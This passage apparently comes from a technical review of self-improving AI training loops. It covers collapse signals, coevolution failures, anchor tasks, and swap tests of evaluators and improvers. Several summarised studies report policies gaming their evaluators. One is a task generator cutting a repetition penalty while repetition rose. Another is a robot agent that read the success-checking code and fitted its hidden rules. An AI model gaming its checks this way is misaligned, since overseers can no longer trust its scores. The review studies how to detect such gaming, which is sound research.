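| Basic loop | 28.9 (15) | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) |
| Absolute Zero | 41.6 (15) | 47.2 (7) | 48.1 (8) | 48.3 (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.3 (15) | 47.9 (8) | 48.6 (10) | 48.7 (9) |
| R-Diverse | 45.5 (15) | 48.4 (7) | 49.6 (9) | 49.9 (8) |
| Average of all six | 39.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

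Stopping by information gain recovered most of the lost accuracy without labelled problems. The ordinary stopping rule did slightly better where labelled problems were available.

Accuracy eventually fell in all six runs, so they can't show how often this alarm would stop a healthy loop too soon. An alarm that always went off after several rounds would also look good on these runs, and Wang and colleagues don't compare this one with stopping every run at round 7. J-Zero would be a better test for false alarms because it improved through all ten rounds that its developers ran.

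The formula suggests when false alarms are likely. If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, then

gain = KL divergence of the new round from the old + change in entropy

The gain is zero if the two rounds have the same distribution of text. But a policy can keep learning from familiar kinds of task, especially if it still gets many of them wrong. The two terms can also cancel, because the change in entropy is negative when the text becomes more predictable. A loop that moved to new but simpler tasks could therefore set off the alarm.

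Misses are also possible, because the calculation doesn't check whether a task makes sense or an answer is right. Nonsense is hard to predict, so a generator that drifted towards it could keep the gain high. Wang and colleagues report one miss, which had a different cause. When they switched a loop from mathematics to programming, the alarm from a small model trained on the last mathematics round came two rounds after the peak. Retraining the small model on the first programming round moved the alarm to one round before the peak.

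### When the fall is too fast

A signal also has to come early enough to act on. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems, with the tasks and the grading program held fixed. Only the policy changed, so the study shows how quickly a policy can fail but doesn't test coupling. In one long run, the 7B model's first-attempt success rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, but was close to zero by step 200.

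Lin then trained models in chains of ten campaigns of up to 20 steps each. On average, the largest one-step drop accounted for 78% of the fall from a campaign's peak to its end, which suggests that a check at the end of each campaign would come too late. Noise may exaggerate this figure, because it is based on the largest drop and the average fall was only about 18 percentage points. Lin proposes entropy, the variety of samples and the size of the training updates as signals that might change first, but doesn't test them.

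A simpler remedy was to carry forward the best checkpoint from each campaign and end the next one three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked. With this rule, the 7B model finished the chain at an average of 22.2% over three runs, compared with 11.8% over five runs without it. The confidence intervals overlap, and Lin gives the untrained model's score as 25%. The rule may have reduced the damage, but training still seems to have left the model no better than at the start.

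Those runs used REINFORCE, an older method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't normalize rewards within a group. When Lin combined the stopping rule with GRPO, two of three runs improved by 2.7 and 3.7 points. The third fell from about 33% to zero in the final campaign. The rule relies on the timing of the previous peak, so it can't detect a sudden fall in the current campaign.

He et al. report that training on internal rewards follows the same pattern of rise and collapse under every method they tested, and that the timing depends more on the starting model than on engineering choices. They propose a measure based on when the collapse occurs, the Model Collapse Step, to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning.

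This could help a developer choose a starting model, but it isn't designed to monitor a loop in progress. It could also give the wrong forecast for a loop with a task generator. Pu and colleagues used the same starting model throughout, and whether it collapsed depended on the gate.

### Training on the warning signal

It may seem natural to add a useful signal to the reward. For the agreement gap, this achieves nothing new:

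agreement − (agreement − accuracy) = accuracy

Subtracting the gap from the agreement reward turns it into a reward for correct answers, which requires the correct answer to every training task. If a developer has labels for only a small sample, the policy may improve on that sample alone, and the gap there would no longer match the gap on the rest of the training data.

A policy can raise its entropy without improving anything by making more random choices. Chae and colleagues suggest rewarding entropy to preserve exploration, but they don't test whether it would still reveal problems once it is rewarded. Rewarding the share of admitted tasks has a similar weakness. R-Zero's gate accepts many ambiguous questions, so a generator could raise its share by writing more of them.

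R-Zero's repetition penalty is the clearest example of a signal losing its usefulness. The loop trained its generator to reduce the penalty, which fell while actual repetition rose.

The evidence on information gain is mixed. Wang and colleagues' system, ATRI, gives more weight to questions and answers with a high gain and also uses the gain to decide when to stop. The 4B model averaged 53.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks with both features and 51.3 with the weighting alone, so stopping still helped when the loop was training on the signal. But the comparison doesn't show whether the alarm still came before the peak. The weighting also encourages the generator to write unusual text, which could keep the gain high and delay the alarm even if the policy had nothing left to learn.

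## Testing new policies against saved tasks and opponents

Researchers in evolutionary computation ran into the problem of moving scores in the 1990s. Their programs keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the best ones with random changes and discard the rest. In 1990, Daniel Hillis tried to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021), he tested the networks on a second evolving population, made up of lists, rather than on random lists. The lists scored well when the networks failed to sort them. This approach, called competitive coevolution, significantly improved his results.

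In Hillis's system, the sorting networks correspond to the policy and the lists to the tasks, so a network's score against the current lists is a kind of internal score. But the evaluator never changed, because the test was always whether a list ended up in order.

### The Red Queen effect and four kinds of failure

The Red Queen effect means that a policy facing opponents that keep improving has to improve just to keep the same score. If foxes and rabbits both become faster, the foxes may catch no more rabbits than before. The biologist Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) points out that a flat score can mean that neither side is improving or that both are. A rising score can mean that the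 other side is getting worse.

Coevolution can also stop producing progress altogether. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, list four ways this happens.

- **Cycling:** both sides keep abandoning and rediscovering the same strategies, like players going round and round in rock-paper-scissors.
- **Disengagement:** the opponents are so weak or so strong that there is nothing to learn from them. A chess beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, whichever opening they try.
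- **Overspecialisation:** a policy learns to beat some opponents and neglects the rest. A mathematics policy whose task generator writes only algebra may never learn geometry.
- **Forgetting:** a policy loses an ability it once had. A robot that learned to catch prey hiding in corners may lose the skill after the prey stop hiding.

Disengagement is the same problem GRPO has when every answer in a group earns the same reward. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge demonstrate it with a simple game in which each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. When random changes were equally likely to produce ones and zeros, both populations climbed to 100 ones. When the changes favoured ones in one population and zeros in the other, the populations disengaged. Without selection, the favoured population should drift towards 75 ones and the other towards 25, so even the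 winning side ends up worse than it would against a well-matched opponent.

One remedy, which Cartlidge and Bullock proposed in the early 2000s, is to stop rewarding tests for winning every contest. If a test defeats a share *x* of the solutions, its reward is

2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²

where *v* is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The reward is highest when *x* = *v*. At *v* = 0.5 it becomes 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest for a test that defeats half the solutions and zero for one that defeats all of them. R-Zero's difficulty reward aims at the same target, about two decades later.

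### How every new policy can win without any progress

Suppose a policy plays rock in round 1, paper in round 2, scissors in round 3, then rock again, and so on. Each new policy beats the one before it, so a developer who compares only consecutive rounds sees an improvement every time.

Suppose the developer saves the first three policies and tests every later policy against all of them, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Rock draws with rock, loses to paper and beats scissors, so it scores 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. Paper and scissors also score 50%. After 300 rounds and 299 wins in a row, the latest policy scores no higher against the saved set than the first.

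Simione and Nolfi describe how two populations can fall into a cycle like this. Suppose predators use strategy A, which works against prey strategy B. The prey switch to C, a small change from B that defeats A. The predators respond with D, a small change from A that defeats C. If B works against D, the prey go back to B and the predators return to A. Every switch improved results against the current opponents, yet both populations are back where they started. Biologists have found such cycles in side-blotched lizards.

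### CIAO plots and master tournaments

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced CIAO ("current individual against ancestral opponents"), a test for real progress.

1. Save the best member of each population in every generation.
2. Test each saved individual against the saved opponents from earlier generations.
3. Mark each win and loss on a grid, with the individual's generation along one side and the opponent's along the other.

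Each individual faces only earlier opponents, so the results fill only a triangle in a table that pairs every generation with every other. The master tournament, which Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi used soon afterwards, adds opponents from later generations and fills the whole table. Earlier opponents can reveal lost abilities, while later ones test whether an individual can handle strategies that neither it nor its ancestors ever met.

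In a self-improving loop, researchers can test policies on the tasks saved from each round instead of against opponents. The same grader has to score every policy on every round's tasks, because an evaluator that changes between rounds can also shift its scoring scale.

The table shows invented success rates, in percent, for policies from six rounds. The cycling rows follow the rock-paper-scissors example, and each round's opponent plays the same move as that round's policy.

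| Pattern | Opponent saved in | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Policy 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Round 1 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Progress | Round 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Cycling | Round 1 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Cycling | Round 6 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Forgetting | Round 1 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Forgetting | Round 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

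In all three patterns, policy 1 scores 50% against the round 1 opponent and policy 6 scores 50% against the round 6 opponent, so a developer who looked only at those internal scores could not tell the patterns apart. Testing every policy on the newest opponents would reveal the cycle but not the forgetting, because forgetting and progress give the same round 6 results.

Grids from real experiments are less orderly. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures that fought over a cube for 500 generations. A full grid, with every champion facing every opposing champion, would have needed 250,000 contests, so they sampled about every tenth generation and ran 2,500. In one run, most of the later champions in one population had similar records. But the champions from around generations 310 and 460 could beat some opponents from around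 generations 410 to 430 that the others could not, which suggests that a useful ability appeared, disappeared and came back.

A count of wins can also be misleading. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, describe one strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498. A master tournament ranks the first higher even if the second beats it head to head. Their alternative, the dominance tournament, keeps a short list of champions and adds a new one only if it beats everyone already on the list. This requires far fewer contests and would stop a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If rock and then paper were on the list, scissors would not be added, because it beats paper but loses to rock. Miconi and Channon object that the method discards much of the information in the grid of results. Strategies that never made the list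 may also beat the latest champion.

Huang and colleagues ran a small master tournament when they tested R-Zero on questions from three iterations. But all the questions came from R-Zero's own task generators, so the test could not reveal weaknesses on kinds of question that those generators never wrote.

### When saved opponents share a blind spot

A run's saved opponents all come from one history. If no predator in that history attacks from behind, the prey never need to guard against such attacks, and a master tournament can show the prey improving steadily even though any attack from behind would catch them.

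In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved some predator and prey robots against current opponents only, and others against a "hall of fame" of earlier champions as well. Miconi and Channon report that the hall of fame made newer robots more reliably better than their ancestors. In some circumstances, however, these robots lost to robots that had evolved without it. Simione and Nolfi suggest that the robots overfitted because the hall of fame contained only a few really different opponents.

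Simione and Nolfi tried to prevent this by holding some opponents back during training. Their system had 80 predators and 80 prey, and the two sides took turns evolving.

1. Choose ten strong prey that differ in which predators they beat, and the predators that do best against each of them.
2. Evolve copies of those predators against the ten prey for 100 generations.
3. Test the ten evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey.
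4. Keep the best 80 predators, giving more weight to results against strong prey.

The 70 prey left out of step 2 act as a validation set. A predator that improves against its ten training opponents but gets worse against the others is likely to lose its place.

The researchers ran this method five times for 150,000 generations. In the run they plotted, the predators' average score against current prey fell over time, even though the predators were getting better at catching prey. On a scale where faster captures score higher, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Predators kept improving against the final generation's prey until about generation 80,000, and prey kept improving against the final generation's predators until about generation 120,000. A basic algorithm that tested every predator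 against every prey, without holding any back, produced no detectable progress against past or future opponents.

These opponents still came from the same populations, and the held-back ones helped to decide which robots survived, so they are not an independent test. A better option, which Simione and Nolfi describe and Thomas Miconi used in 2009, is to test successive generations against opponents from a separate run. Simione and Nolfi came closest to this when they tested their final robots against final robots from the other algorithms' runs. Their robots did better against these opponents than against opponents from their own method. This suggests that the method produces stronger robots, but it doesn't measure progress over time.

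In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) recommend measuring progress against opponents in general by testing policies against opponents from independent runs. They compared four algorithms, three of which used archives, and found that all four eventually made such progress, though at different rates. So an archive can produce general improvement but doesn't guarantee it. An updated version of Simione and Nolfi's method did best. One of the archive methods filled its archive from ten separate populations to make the opponents more varied.

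Separate runs can still share blind spots. The robots have the same bodies, arena and learning algorithm in every run, and two language-model loops that start from the same base model begin with the same gaps in knowledge and skill. Tasks written by people or by an unrelated model are a stronger test.

### Digital Red Queen: progress against human-written programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) tested coevolved programs against human-written opponents in Core War, a 1984 programming game. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised the warriors. In each round, the system searched for a warrior that could defeat the previous champions, and the best one became the next champion. The simulator decided every battle, so the evaluator never changed.

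The search first ran for a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting warriors could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human ones, but on average each could beat or tie with only 27.9% by itself, so they were clearly overspecialised.

They then ran the full system 96 times, starting each run from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. On average, the share of these warriors that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior, which the researchers picked as a strong example, beat or tied 84.5% of them. Each run's starting warrior may have been among the 317, but a single warrior could account for only 0.3 percentage points of a champion's score. These results are good evidence that programs can make independently measured progress by adapting to one another.

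When each round's warrior faced only the latest champion, the system produced many trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Making each new warrior face up to ten earlier champions cut the number of these cycles by 77%. The average score against human-written warriors rose either way, so the progress didn't depend on eliminating cycles. However, even the version that faced only the latest champion had some memory, because the search in each round started from all the earlier champions.

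The separate runs also became more alike in which human-written warriors they could beat, although their code remained just as varied. If each run had mainly been adapting to its own history, the results should have differed more. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence as weak and visible only across many runs.

More rounds also mean more searching, which could explain part of the improvement. A single-opponent search with the same total search budget would help separate the effect of extra searching from the effect of changing opponents. Because the simulator is a fixed and reliable grader, the experiment supports letting tasks and opponents change but offers no evidence about changing the evaluator.

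### Putting policies and tasks on one scale

Testing every saved policy on every saved task is expensive. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch developed for human tests, can estimate the missing results if each policy has an ability and each task has a difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A policy has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance is 73% if its ability is 1 above the difficulty and 27% if it is 1 below.

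*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to rank 19 language models. Each model wrote 30 mathematics problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. Removing 11 flawed problems left 10,062 results, from which the researchers jointly estimated the models' abilities and the problems' difficulties.

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding the same constant *c* to every ability and difficulty changes nothing:

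(ability + *c*) − (difficulty + *c*) = ability − difficulty

Two rounds cannot be compared if they have no tasks or policies in common. Suppose that a policy solves half its tasks in round 1 and its successor solves half of a new set in round 2. If the first policy's ability and its tasks' difficulty are all at 0 on a shared scale, the second policy and its tasks could all be at 0, +2 or −2, which would mean that the policy had stayed the same, become much better or become much worse. The expected results are the same in all three cases, so collecting more answers within each round would not help to distinguish them.

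A fixed reference solves the problem. Xu and colleagues give one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, a permanent rating of 1500 and rate the others against it, on a scale where a difference of 1 in ability equals about 174 rating points. GPT-5.4, the best solver, has a rating of 2268, so it has a predicted 98.8% chance of solving a problem that Grok would solve half the time.

A loop can instead use some of the same tasks, called anchors, in both rounds. Suppose the anchors have a difficulty of 0 and the first policy solves half of them, which puts its ability at 0. If the second policy solves 73% of the anchors, its ability is 1. If it also solves half the new tasks, their difficulty must be 1 too. The internal score stayed at 50% because the policy's ability and the tasks' difficulty rose by the same amount.

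The Rasch model assumes that one number can describe a policy's ability, so it can't represent a cycle. It would give rock, paper and scissors the same rating and predict that each has a 50% chance of winning any contest, although most of the results are certain. A developer therefore still needs some of the original grid to check the model's predictions.

Like a solve rate, the formula doesn't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one. *MathDuels* guards against this by having GPT-5.4 check each problem that at least one model appeared to get wrong. When Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the checks on 414 problems, it made the same decision to keep or exclude the problem in 97.5% of cases. Both models were also competing in the ranking, so a grader from outside it would be safer.

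### How anchor tasks wear out

Anchor tasks become less informative as the policy improves. With 200 anchors at a difficulty of 0, raising a policy's ability from 0 to 1 reduces the expected number of failures from 100 to about 54. Raising it from 5 to 6 reduces the number only from 1.3 to 0.5, a change too small to measure. Even among the new problems in *MathDuels*, 39% were solved by every model other than the one that wrote them, so those problems did not distinguish between the solvers.

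Anchors can also leak into training, which inflates the estimates of both the policy's ability and the difficulty of its tasks. Suppose close copies of the anchors enter the pool, and a policy whose true ability is still 0 learns to solve 73% of the anchors. The formula then gives the policy an ability of 1. If the policy solves half the new tasks, the formula also gives those tasks a difficulty of 1, although their true difficulty is 0.

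Testing a saved copy of the first policy on the new tasks can reveal this error, because that copy hasn't trained on the leaked anchors. If it also solves half the new tasks, those tasks are no harder than the old ones, and the second policy's apparent gain came from the anchors.

Developers can replace worn-out anchors gradually, keeping some old ones each time to link the new set to the old scale. Newer models may be a good source of harder replacements. In *MathDuels*, 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest models were missed by at least one of the three previous best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the other models' problems. But each replacement adds some error to the scale. If every link has an independent error of 0.1 in ability, the accumulated error after 25 links is about 0.5. Running the first saved policy on the latest anchors links them directly to the original scale,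 as long as the policy can solve some of them.

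## Swapping and freezing parts of the loop

Running an old policy on new tasks changes one part of the loop and keeps the rest fixed. CIAO plots and master tournaments swap policies and opponents in this way, under one fixed grader. If the evaluator also changes during training, developers have to swap saved evaluators too.

### A grid of saved parts

Suppose a developer saves the policy, a set of tasks and the evaluator early in a run and again late in the run. Choosing one version of each gives eight combinations. Scoring them all takes only four sets of answers, because each policy answers each set of tasks once and both evaluators grade the same answers.

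In the invented example below, the loop's own score rises from 0.60 with early versions of all three parts to 0.80 with late versions.

| Tasks | Evaluator | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Early | Late | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Late | Early | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Late | Late | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The late policy scores hardly better than the early one on the early tasks with either evaluator. On the late tasks, the late policy's answers score 0.80 with the late evaluator, but the same answers score 0.60 with the early one. The early policy scores only 0.58 on the late tasks with the late evaluator, so those tasks aren't simply easier and that evaluator doesn't grade every policy leniently. The gain appears only when the late policy, late tasks and late evaluator are combined, which is an extreme case of coupling.

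If a developer replaces one part at a time and credits each part with the change that follows, the credit here depends on the order. Replacing the policy, then the tasks, then the evaluator takes the score from 0.60 to 0.61, 0.60 and 0.80, so nearly all the gain seems to come from the evaluator. In the reverse order, the score goes from 0.60 to 0.59, 0.58 and 0.80, and the gain seems to come from the policy.

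A real improvement on harder tasks would look very different:

| Tasks | Evaluator | Early policy | Late policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Early | Late | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Late | Early | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Late | Late | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The loop's own score stays at 0.60, but the late policy beats the early one by about 0.25 in every row. The early policy does much worse on the late tasks, which shows that those tasks are harder. The choice of evaluator makes almost no difference.

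The developer still needs an outside grader, because the grid can make a false gain look real or a real gain look false. A false gain can look real if both evaluators make the same mistake. In a grid, Zhou's trained policy would have looked better under both the early and the late judge, although its accuracy had not improved.

The grid can also make a real gain look false. In the first table, the late policy may have learned something valuable that the early evaluator can't detect, as Chu and colleagues expect when a policy improves beyond what its evaluator can judge. An outside grader can check this by marking the same four sets of answers. If it scores the late policy at about 0.80 on the late tasks and the early policy at about 0.58, the gain is real. If it scores both at about 0.58, the late evaluator is accepting wrong answers.

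With 500 tasks, each score in a grid has a standard error of about 0.02, so the values from 0.58 to 0.62 in the first table are hard to tell apart.

### Changing the criteria for a robot's success

In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) swap the evaluator in a loop that controls a simulated two-armed robot. One language model writes the code that moves the robot and never changes. A second agent studies five practice attempts at a task and revises a library of reusable code and notes, which the first model then uses. After five rounds, the researchers test the library on 20 new layouts of the task.

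In one version of this loop, the learning agent saw only whether each attempt succeeded. In the other, it could also see partial scores and read the program that decides success. This program often requires more than the robot's instructions mention. In one button-pressing task, for example, the robot has to press the blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses, but the instructions don't say so.

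On nine tasks where the criteria matched the instructions, the two versions did about equally well, with success rates of 80.6% for the agent that read the criteria and 83.3% for the one that didn't. On 16 tasks where the criteria didn't match the instructions, the agent that read the criteria did much better, with a success rate of 51.6% compared with 27.8%.

Huang, Bi and colleagues then rewrote the criteria for those 16 tasks to check only what the instructions ask, and regraded the same attempts. The agent that had read the original criteria now scored 45.0%, compared with 47.2% for the agent that hadn't. Since only the criteria had changed, the first agent's earlier lead had come from fitting the original ones. That lead fell by 25.9 points, but the size of the drop is uncertain (95% interval 4.7 to 54.4) because it varied a lot between tasks.

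They also repeated the learning on ten of the tasks with an agent that read the rewritten criteria, which produced a two-by-two grid of libraries and evaluators.

| Criteria the agent read while learning | Success under original criteria | Success under rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.0% | 45.0% |
| Rewritten | 13.5% | 65.0% |

Each library did best under the criteria its agent had read. The drop from 65.0% to 13.5% is steeper because the original criteria include hidden rules this agent never saw. In a pouring task, its library succeeded on 19 of 20 layouts under the rewritten criteria but on none under the original criteria, which also require the robot to set the bottle upright afterwards.

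The grid alone can't show which criteria are better. Huang, Bi and colleagues argue for the rewritten criteria because these follow the instructions. They wrote these criteria themselves, but they also checked by hand every attempt whose result changed. Each run used a fixed evaluator, so the study shows how a policy fits criteria that the learning agent can read, but not what happens when the policy and evaluator adapt to each other.

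### Changing a skill bank at successive checkpoints

Some loops adapt the policy to a skill bank, a collection of written advice that an agent consults while it works. They train the policy, add or revise skills, and train the policy again. Researchers usually report how well the final policy performs with the final bank. But people may edit the bank after release more often than they retrain the policy.

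Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, tested how well policies cope with such edits. They took the final bank from a finished run and made altered copies in five ways:

- rewording the skills without changing their meaning;
- making the skills incomplete, by deleting steps or adding irrelevant material;
- replacing the recommended strategy with a wrong one;
- adding, removing or mixing versions of whole skills;
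- removing the bank altogether.

They then took policy checkpoints from successive points in the run and tested each with the original skill bank and with every altered version. The banks stayed the same, so only the policy differed between checkpoints. When an alteration changed only the text of the skills, the policy received the same skills as before with the altered text, so a different selection of skills can't explain the results.

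The table shows success rates for a method called SkillRL on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

| Training step | Final bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Wrong strategies | No bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 12.1% | 21.7% |
| 20 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 27.9% |
| 40 | 55.2% | 50.7% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 46.0% |
| 60 | 71.2% | 65.4% | 67.0% | 71.1% | 61.4% |
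| 90 | 88.8% | 77.6% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 73.3% |

At step 0, the policy scored highest with no bank, and replacing the bank's real strategies with wrong ones raised its score by 6.9 points. It had never trained with the bank's skills, which seem to have hindered it. By step 90, the policy relied on the bank, and the same replacement lowered its score by 11.7 points.

Feng and colleagues blame the rule for accepting new skills. These loops tend to keep a version of the skill bank if it helps the current policy. If the loop compared every possible wording and kept the one that worked best for the final policy, a later rewording could not raise that policy's score. It might still help the early policy, because the loop did not use that policy to choose the wording.

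This argument is an idealization, because real loops try far fewer versions. But across six combinations of method and benchmark, altering the text didn't clearly improve a final policy's score in any of the 18 tests. The argument also implies that if a loop instead kept the version that made the policy do worst, any change to that version could only help or make no difference. J-Zero's task generator is closer to this case, because it gets a higher reward when the policy scores lower.

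In five of the six combinations, at least one kind of altered text became significantly more harmful as training went on. Each result comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear how much the pattern would vary between runs.

For the final policies, the most harmful kind of altered text lowered the success rate by 4.9 to 12.6 points, which was 52% to 93% of the gain from using the original bank instead of none. In three of the six combinations, simple rewording did the most harm, which suggests that these policies relied partly on the exact wording. The wrong-strategy banks may still have contained some useful advice, because the altered skills kept their titles and no automated check confirmed that the strategies were wrong.

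### Useful specialization or dependence

A policy that makes good use of a skill bank will do worse when the bank changes, so a drop in performance after a swap does not prove that training went wrong.

The ALFWorld results partly support this objection. During training, the policy's score rose by 83.6 points with the final bank and by 51.6 points without a bank, so much of the improvement didn't depend on the bank. In all six combinations, the final policy also did better with any of the altered texts than without a bank.

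Whether specialization is useful depends on what the policy has adapted to. A skill bank is deployed with the policy, so adapting closely to it is valuable as long as the bank stays the same. Developers can measure this value by testing the late policy and bank together on new tasks with an outside grader, then repeating the test after realistic edits to the bank.

The loop's evaluator usually has no role once the policy is in use, so fitting it is useful only as far as its grades are right. To tell whether the policy has learned a real skill or has only fit the evaluator, developers need a second grader that measures the same goal without the same errors. They also need new tasks, since the policy may have learned a correct solution that works only on the tasks it practised.

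The robot study includes both tests. The advantage of reading the criteria disappeared when the researchers graded the attempts differently, and it didn't return on new tasks. For each agent, they combined what it had learned on ten tasks into one library, then tested that library on ten other tasks. The robot succeeded in 65 of 200 attempts with an empty library, 71 with the library from the agent that had read the criteria, and 80 with the library from the agent that had seen only success or failure. The difference between 71 and 80 could be chance. But reading the criteria had given a lead of 14.2 percentage points across all 25 original tasks, and a lead of that size would be about 28 extra successes in 200 attempts.

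Briefly retraining the policy with a replacement part, such as a new bank or a new set of tasks, could provide further evidence. A policy that had learned a general skill should recover faster than one that had mostly learned the quirks of the old part. The developer would also have to give the early policy the same retraining, to rule out that the new part is simply easy to learn.

### Why ordinary runs can't show that the improver got better

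Some developers claim that their loop has become better at producing improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use the term "improver" for the procedure that proposes changes. It might be a prompt, a set of scheduling rules or an agent that rewrites code.

They prove that ordinary runs can't test this claim if the improver always changes together with the rest of the system. In their example, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 on average when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. In the run, the early improver works only on A and the late improver works only on B, so the late improver gains more on average even though it is no better than the early one.

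| Starting system | Gain with early improver | Gain with late improver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Never tested |
| B | Never tested | 0.8 |

The late improver is no better than the early one. The gain rises by 0.7 because system B is easier to improve than system A. Comparing only rounds in which the system had the same score doesn't remove this difference, because A and B both score zero.

The run would look the same if the starting system made no difference and the late improver produced eight times the gain. The two explanations differ only in their predictions for the untested combinations, and repeating the run never tests those. The general proof uses the same idea. Any set of results from such runs can be explained entirely by the starting system, with no effect from the improver.

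The result applies exactly only if each version of the rest of the system is always paired with the same improver. Random updates can break this condition by pairing the same version with different improvers in different runs. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that loops come close to meeting it if they change their improver only through their own accepted changes.

The problem can also hide progress. When a policy is near its performance ceiling, its gains may shrink even while the improver gets better.

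### The swap test and the frozen-part comparison

A swap test covers the missing combinations of improver and starting system. The developer makes two copies of a starting system, lets the early improver work on one and the late improver on the other, and gives both improvers the same budget. An outside grader then scores the results. Because both improvers started from the same system, a consistent difference in scores must come from the improvers.

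The result may depend on the starting system. An improver that is good at fixing basic mistakes may help a weak system but add little to a strong one. The developer should therefore either limit the claim to the starting system tested or average the results over a stated set of starting systems.

The starting copies must also differ only in the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected one comparison because the later improver came with research notes that already contained parts of solutions. Those notes could have raised the score even if the improver had become no better at finding solutions.

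A developer can measure the total effect of letting a part change by running the whole loop twice from the same starting point, once with the part changing and once with it frozen. The two runs soon produce different systems, so a difference in their final results doesn't show that the latest version of the part is better than the first. If the part is the improver, for example, the difference could come from an early change that made the system easier to improve, even if the latest improver is no better than the original.

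J-Zero's frozen-judge test, a comparison of this kind, suggests that letting the judge change produced a better policy. It doesn't show whether the last judge would train a given policy better than the first. A developer needs the frozen-judge comparison to decide whether to keep updating the judge, and a swap test to support a claim that the judge has become a better trainer.

Swap tests are rare. The census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng includes 26 studies that call their own system recursive self-improvement and claim a better improver, but only four of them ran a swap test with matched budgets.

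### MetaRSI: a positive result

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one of those four studies, describes a system that can create training data, edit the prompts and tools around a language model, or retrain the model itself. A scheduler selects which of these to do next, and a higher-level procedure revises the scheduler after each round. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, performs all these roles, while fixed tests and answer keys determine the scores.

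After the first round, the researchers made two copies of the improved system and ran one more round on each with the same budget. One copy used the original improver and the other used the revised improver. The original improver raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and the revised one by 7.2.

The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 and 1.7 points on two sets of software tasks, 2.6 points on 100 science questions and 3.3 points on 60 mathematics problems. The 3.3-point lead amounts to only two of the 60 problems, although Tan and colleagues averaged the results over five runs. They also tested only one revision of the improver, so the results can't show whether later revisions would bring further gains.

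The first round raised the average score by 10.9 points, and the revised improver added only 7.2 in the second. The swap test suggests that the improver had got better, but that the system was harder to improve after the first round. Without that test, the smaller gain could be mistaken for evidence that the improver had got worse.

Tan and colleagues also continued both versions to five rounds. The total gain was 26.2 points when the improver kept changing and 20.7 when it didn't. After the second round, the comparison was no longer a swap test, because the two improvers were working on different systems. The gain per round shrank in both versions, to 1.4 points in the fifth round with the changing improver and 0.7 with the fixed one.

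### AIDE²: an inconclusive result

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that writes and improves code for machine-learning research. Their system, AIDE², also rewrites the agent's own code and keeps versions that score higher on hidden evaluations. In the original eight-day run, the system accepted seven rewrites, all proposed by a separate agent that people had developed over two years.

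The researchers then tested whether an agent that the loop had produced could do the rewriting better than the human-built agent. They started six new runs of 50 steps each from the best agent found in the first 50 steps. This agent rewrote its own code in three of the runs, and the human-built agent did the rewriting in the other three.

The agent from the loop and the human-built agent had almost identical average final scores, 0.780 and 0.782. The agent from the loop got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one. It may therefore be faster, but Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because three runs of each agent are too few.

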